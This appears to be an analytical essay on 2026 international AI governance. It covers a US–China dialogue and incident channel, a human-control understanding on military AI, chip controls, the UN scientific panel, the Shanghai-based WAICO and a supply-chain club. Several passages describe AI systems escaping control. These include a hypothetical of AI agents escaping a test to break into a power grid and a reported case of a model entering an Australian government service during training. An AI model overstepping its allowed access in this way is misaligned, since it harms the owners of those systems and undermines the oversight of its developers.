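| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Holds talks and passes on warnings | Prevent accidents and misunderstandings |
| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers | Publishes assessments | Give governments common evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN member states | Discusses policy | Turn the evidence into direction for policymakers |
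| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Promotes cooperation and shared governance | Make AI beneficial, safe and fair |
| Supply-chain agreement | Nine governments | Identifies and protects technology and suppliers | Reduce risks involving China |

As far as is publicly known, none of these can stop a company from training a dangerous model. An arrangement can reduce the danger only if it includes the countries that could cause it and lets them check on one another. One meant to spread the gains from AI has to give poorer countries benefits or a say.

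### A dialogue and a warning line

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Beijing would learn about American AI in return. Both could benefit, because a government that overestimates its rival may race harder than it needs to.

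Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump made the dialogue a standing arrangement and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

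Only weeks before the U.S.-China deal on AI, Trump had called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, and Chinese state-backed media had accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes this change of tone and quotes both governments' statements on the deal. The statements are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange, which the Americans promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

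The incident channel still lacks most of what it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents it covered or what should happen after a warning. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

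Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the computers of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials can see the intrusion but not its cause, and think an accident and an attack equally likely. A prompt American warning could reassure them. But once a channel for such warnings exists, the lack of a warning suggests an attack. If Washington reports nine in ten accidents and never warns of a deliberate attack, the chance that an unannounced intrusion is an attack rises from 50 to 91 per cent. The channel would make reported accidents less dangerous but unreported ones more dangerous, because Chinese officials would be more likely to mistake them for attacks.

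That is still a good bargain, but it depends on companies, because a government can't report an accident that a company hasn't noticed or hasn't disclosed. A government planning an attack could also use the channel to pass it off as an accident. The other side would then want proof, such as records of the agents' instructions, which might reveal trade secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

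The channel also excludes all other countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Under the September deal, the United States would have no duty to warn Australia about a similar incident.

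### The missing November session

China's negotiators seem to have had a detailed agenda for the November AI talks with the United States. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a reprint of a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Finally, they would bring more countries into the discussion.

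The second subject is the most promising, because it would oblige the two sides to use the telephone line. The American plans were vaguer. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

There is no public sign that the session took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred the question to another department (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, the governments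 still had not published a date.

The session may have been held in private. The Americans could also argue that the earlier technical conversations, or the presidents' meeting in November, fulfilled a promise to talk "by November". Either way, neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a rule for reporting one.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has suggested a way around a slow federal government. He told the Chinese account that his state could build trust first and let others copy what worked. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, but California could pass its own rule on reporting incidents, which would cover most of the leading American developers, and China could adopt a matching one.

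### Shenzhen and the human in the loop

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. An understanding about all weapons would go much further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

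How much the agreement between Trump and Xi covers depends on its wording, and Bessent gave more than one version. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. If an officer approved an attack at dawn and a thousand drones then chose their own targets until dusk, the attack would violate the first version but satisfy the last.

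The Chinese account was less detailed. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry reported Xi's call to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but described no specific mechanism. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

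An understanding between states to keep humans in charge of weapons would be very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer or a computer chose a target, and engineers can remove a requirement for human approval with a software update. The understanding would therefore hold mainly where each side would keep a human in charge anyway. That is probably true of nuclear weapons, since no leader wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, but less likely for drone swarms and air defence, where the side that waits for a human may lose.

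### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence for it. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting its own exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, and in October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI.

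Bessent saw no contradiction between the chip controls and the military understanding. He argued that American developers had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Keeping humans involved, he said, had nothing to do with competition. The history of arms control partly supports him, because Washington and Moscow limited some weapons while competing in others.

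A serious AI agreement would use chips for enforcement. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s and was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States can no longer punish a violation by cutting off chips, and inspectors who count chips leaving Western and Taiwanese factories will miss a growing share of the total. A cloud company can also see how much computing power a Chinese customer rents in Singapore, but outsiders can see much less if that customer moves to a data centre in China.

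The controls may still be the right choice, since they may well keep China further behind for some years, and an agreement that could make use of the chips may never come. But a government that wanted both a longer lead and an agreement would have to choose between using its advantage now and saving some of it to bargain with.

Trump has shown little interest in such a bargain. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the November summit he opposed global regulation that, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, could "control or stifle" AI. The measures he has accepted, a telephone line and a statement about human involvement, would not slow any American developer.

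The two governments may be right to begin with easier subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that early results in farm trade could build trust for harder subjects such as AI and chips. But the trust is partly personal. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and American law requires Trump to leave office in January 2029. Regular meetings between officials would last longer, and the Beijing researcher Wang Zichen saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

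The deal has the best possible membership for controlling frontier AI, because nearly all the leading developers are in the two countries. It has no verification measures yet. It also gives poorer countries no vote and no money, although they would benefit if it prevented a disaster.

### Evidence for 193 countries

The United Nations gives every country a place in its discussions of AI but no power over developers. A resolution of all 193 member states established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 researchers come from many disciplines and regions. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva the following week.

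Finlay (2026) writes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel collects evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Finlay co-led the Geneva session on safety and heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies. She compares present AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She wants the panel to work with an international network of institutes that measure and evaluate AI.

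Washington and Beijing have to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, and each will suspect a definition that the other wrote. A definition from 40 scientists of many nationalities would be easier for both to accept. But shared evidence doesn't guarantee that states will act together. The UN's climate panel has assessed climate science since 1988, yet global emissions kept rising for decades.

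Finlay's more hopeful precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization. Governments founded it in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules with one framework, and accident rates fell dramatically over time. Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. An airline needs permission to land abroad, so even a small country can turn away an unsafe one, whereas an AI developer can serve customers abroad over the internet. The Soviet Union also stayed out until 1970 without ruining the organisation, because an unsafe Soviet airliner mostly endangered the people on board. A dangerous AI system in a country outside an AI agreement could harm people everywhere.

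Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much more than talk. The UN can't override a government that disagrees, budget cuts have weakened it, and because it usually decides by consensus, its agreements tend to go only as far as the least willing member will accept. The United States has meanwhile withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. For poorer countries, the UN's most concrete offer would be the proposed global fund for AI, but the money for it still has to be raised.

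### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, but not the United States. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits the members to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit".

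Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China denies that it wants to replace the UN. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and said that talks with the United States were also useful (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

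Xinhua's reports of the agreement set out its principles but not how members will vote or who will pay. For a country like Laos, those rules will matter more than the principles. If each member has one vote and no member provides most of the budget, Laos will have a real say. If China pays for nearly everything, Laos may have an equal vote but little reason to vote against China.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier institution founded by China, gives some idea of what to expect. It opened in Beijing in 2016, and Britain, Germany and Australia joined even though Washington had discouraged its allies from doing so. The bank has financed projects in many poorer countries, and its members gained a new source of loans and some influence over its decisions. But China holds about a quarter of the votes, which lets it veto the most important decisions because they need a three-quarters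 majority.

WAICO includes China but not the United States, the other country most able to build dangerous AI, so it can do little to limit frontier AI development. Its members could still do useful work on training people, sharing data and using AI in farming or medicine. Xi offered other countries 5,000 training places at the conference in Shanghai, which suggests that China will put some money into this kind of help.

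### A club of suppliers

In mid-November the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026)). The number of members is uncertain, since a reporter at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing on 16 November spoke of nine partners, which would make ten governments (曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

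The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form exclusive circles. This comes close to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's view that advanced technologies belong to the world. It also suits China's interests, since the circle she objected to exists partly to keep technology away from Chinese companies. A government that held this principle consistently would also have to share its rare earths and best unreleased models.

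Chatham House sees such clubs as a new kind of alliance. It cites Pax Silica, an American-led group whose members cooperate because they share interests in secure supply chains and economic advantage, with little mention of democracy. It also cites Anton Leicht, who thinks such agreements may eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values did. This is plausible because a member that joined for orders and chips will stay as long as it gets them. But many of the countries where people most need the benefits of AI have nothing to offer such a club, because they lack chip factories, useful minerals and large markets.

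A supply-chain club can check compliance more easily than any of the other bodies, because chips and the machines that make them pass through customs. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit large training runs, a club that already tracked chips could give inspectors some of the records they need. But China would have to accept those records, and it has little reason to trust a group that formed to guard against it.

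### More choice or a deeper divide

A smaller country may get better terms from two powers when they compete for its friendship. In the 1950s Egypt wanted a dam at Aswan and negotiated with both sides in the Cold War. The United States offered to help pay for it, then withdrew the offer in 1956, partly because Egypt was buying Soviet-bloc weapons. Egypt then seized the Suez Canal to raise money for the project, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. The Soviet Union later financed the dam, and Egypt got its electricity.

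Turbov, who leads research on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge's Bennett School, thinks smaller states are already making good use of their choice of partners. The countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations work with the United States on technical standards, engage with China's governance initiative and build skills with India, without committing to any of the three. He says Western policymakers mistake this for indecision. He also argues that the host of a negotiation gains influence by setting its agenda, so a group of countries can have more influence over AI rules than its technology would suggest. The African Union has insisted on helping to write global rules.

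This works as long as a country can belong to several groups at once. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO, a member of the G20 and ASEAN, and one of the 193 states in the UN's Dialogue. Its officials can compare Chinese and American offers and ask each side to improve its own. Laos, with far fewer people and a much smaller market, may receive only one offer.

Countries can lose the option of working with both the United States and China without any country signing an agreement. Under the American measures of 16 November, the owner of a data centre in a third country may have to turn away Chinese customers to keep getting American chips. If China put similar conditions on its own technology, that owner's government would have to pick a side, and it would lose customers or suppliers either way.

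Rival bodies could also compete for members by setting weaker safety requirements. If one organisation required independent safety tests and another did not, governments in a hurry would join the second, and developers would prefer to work in its member countries. Turbov's idea of accepting different rules that protect people equally well could prevent this, but someone would have to judge whether the protection is equal. The UN panel's scientists would be better placed to do that than an organisation that either rival controls.

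### Whether states already govern AI

Chatham House and Turbov disagree about how much these meetings achieve. Chatham House describes cooperation on AI as nearly impossible at present. It cites Washington's reluctance to accept binding commitments and Beijing's secrecy about its models. It adds that most poorer countries want access to AI more than they want rules for it, and that governments no longer agree even on which experts to believe.

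Chatham House also argues that regulators have no hope of matching companies' spending. It cites an estimate that the largest data-centre companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day, while the European Union set aside €1 billion in total for enforcing and implementing its AI law.

Turbov replies, in effect, that people who look only for a grand treaty will miss the rules that already exist. International forums arrived at similar priorities independently, so a quarrel between two presidents can't easily undo the result, and states can still cooperate through other channels if one is blocked. He notes that NATO expects fierce competition over AI but has still set up a board to put its ethical principles into practice. He adds that people can now run capable AI on ordinary computers, so criminals and terrorists may pose threats that once required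 a state.

His last point is the strongest because it changes who must take part. A deal between the United States and China could restrain a handful of large developers, but it would do much less to stop a criminal in a third country who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. Stopping him requires police, hospitals and network operators in many countries, and regional forums are a good way to organise them.

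Turbov and Chatham House partly mean different things by AI governance. When Turbov says that it already exists, he mostly means rules for using AI, such as telling a citizen that a computer helped decide on her loan. Chatham House means enforceable limits on powerful states and companies. Turbov gives no example of a forum that made a frontier developer delay a model or share its profits, so Chatham House is right so far about limits on frontier AI.

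The paper seems too gloomy in two respects. It says competition has stalled discussions, but in the autumn of 2026 the United States and China promised regular talks, an incident channel and limits on military AI. They did so after a summer of accidents in which AI systems broke into other people's computers, so the wait for a crisis may be shorter than the paper predicts. It also omits a reason for the United States to want a treaty. A domestic limit would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free to catch up, whereas a treaty could slow both.

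A few governments can negotiate an agreement and then open it to all others. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this in 1963 with a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. More than 100 governments signed by the end of the year. The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect such tests from a distance. It also reduced radioactive fallout for people in countries that had never had nuclear weapons. France and China refused to sign, and both tested in the atmosphere afterwards, China until 1980.

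A limit on AI would be harder to check than a ban on explosions, but the incident channel could open to other countries in the same way. Washington and Beijing would first agree on what counts as a serious incident. Other governments could then join on the same terms, which would require them to report accidents and entitle them to hear about any that affect them. This would slow the two powers only a little and reveal few of their secrets, and it would give a warning to the next country in Australia's position.
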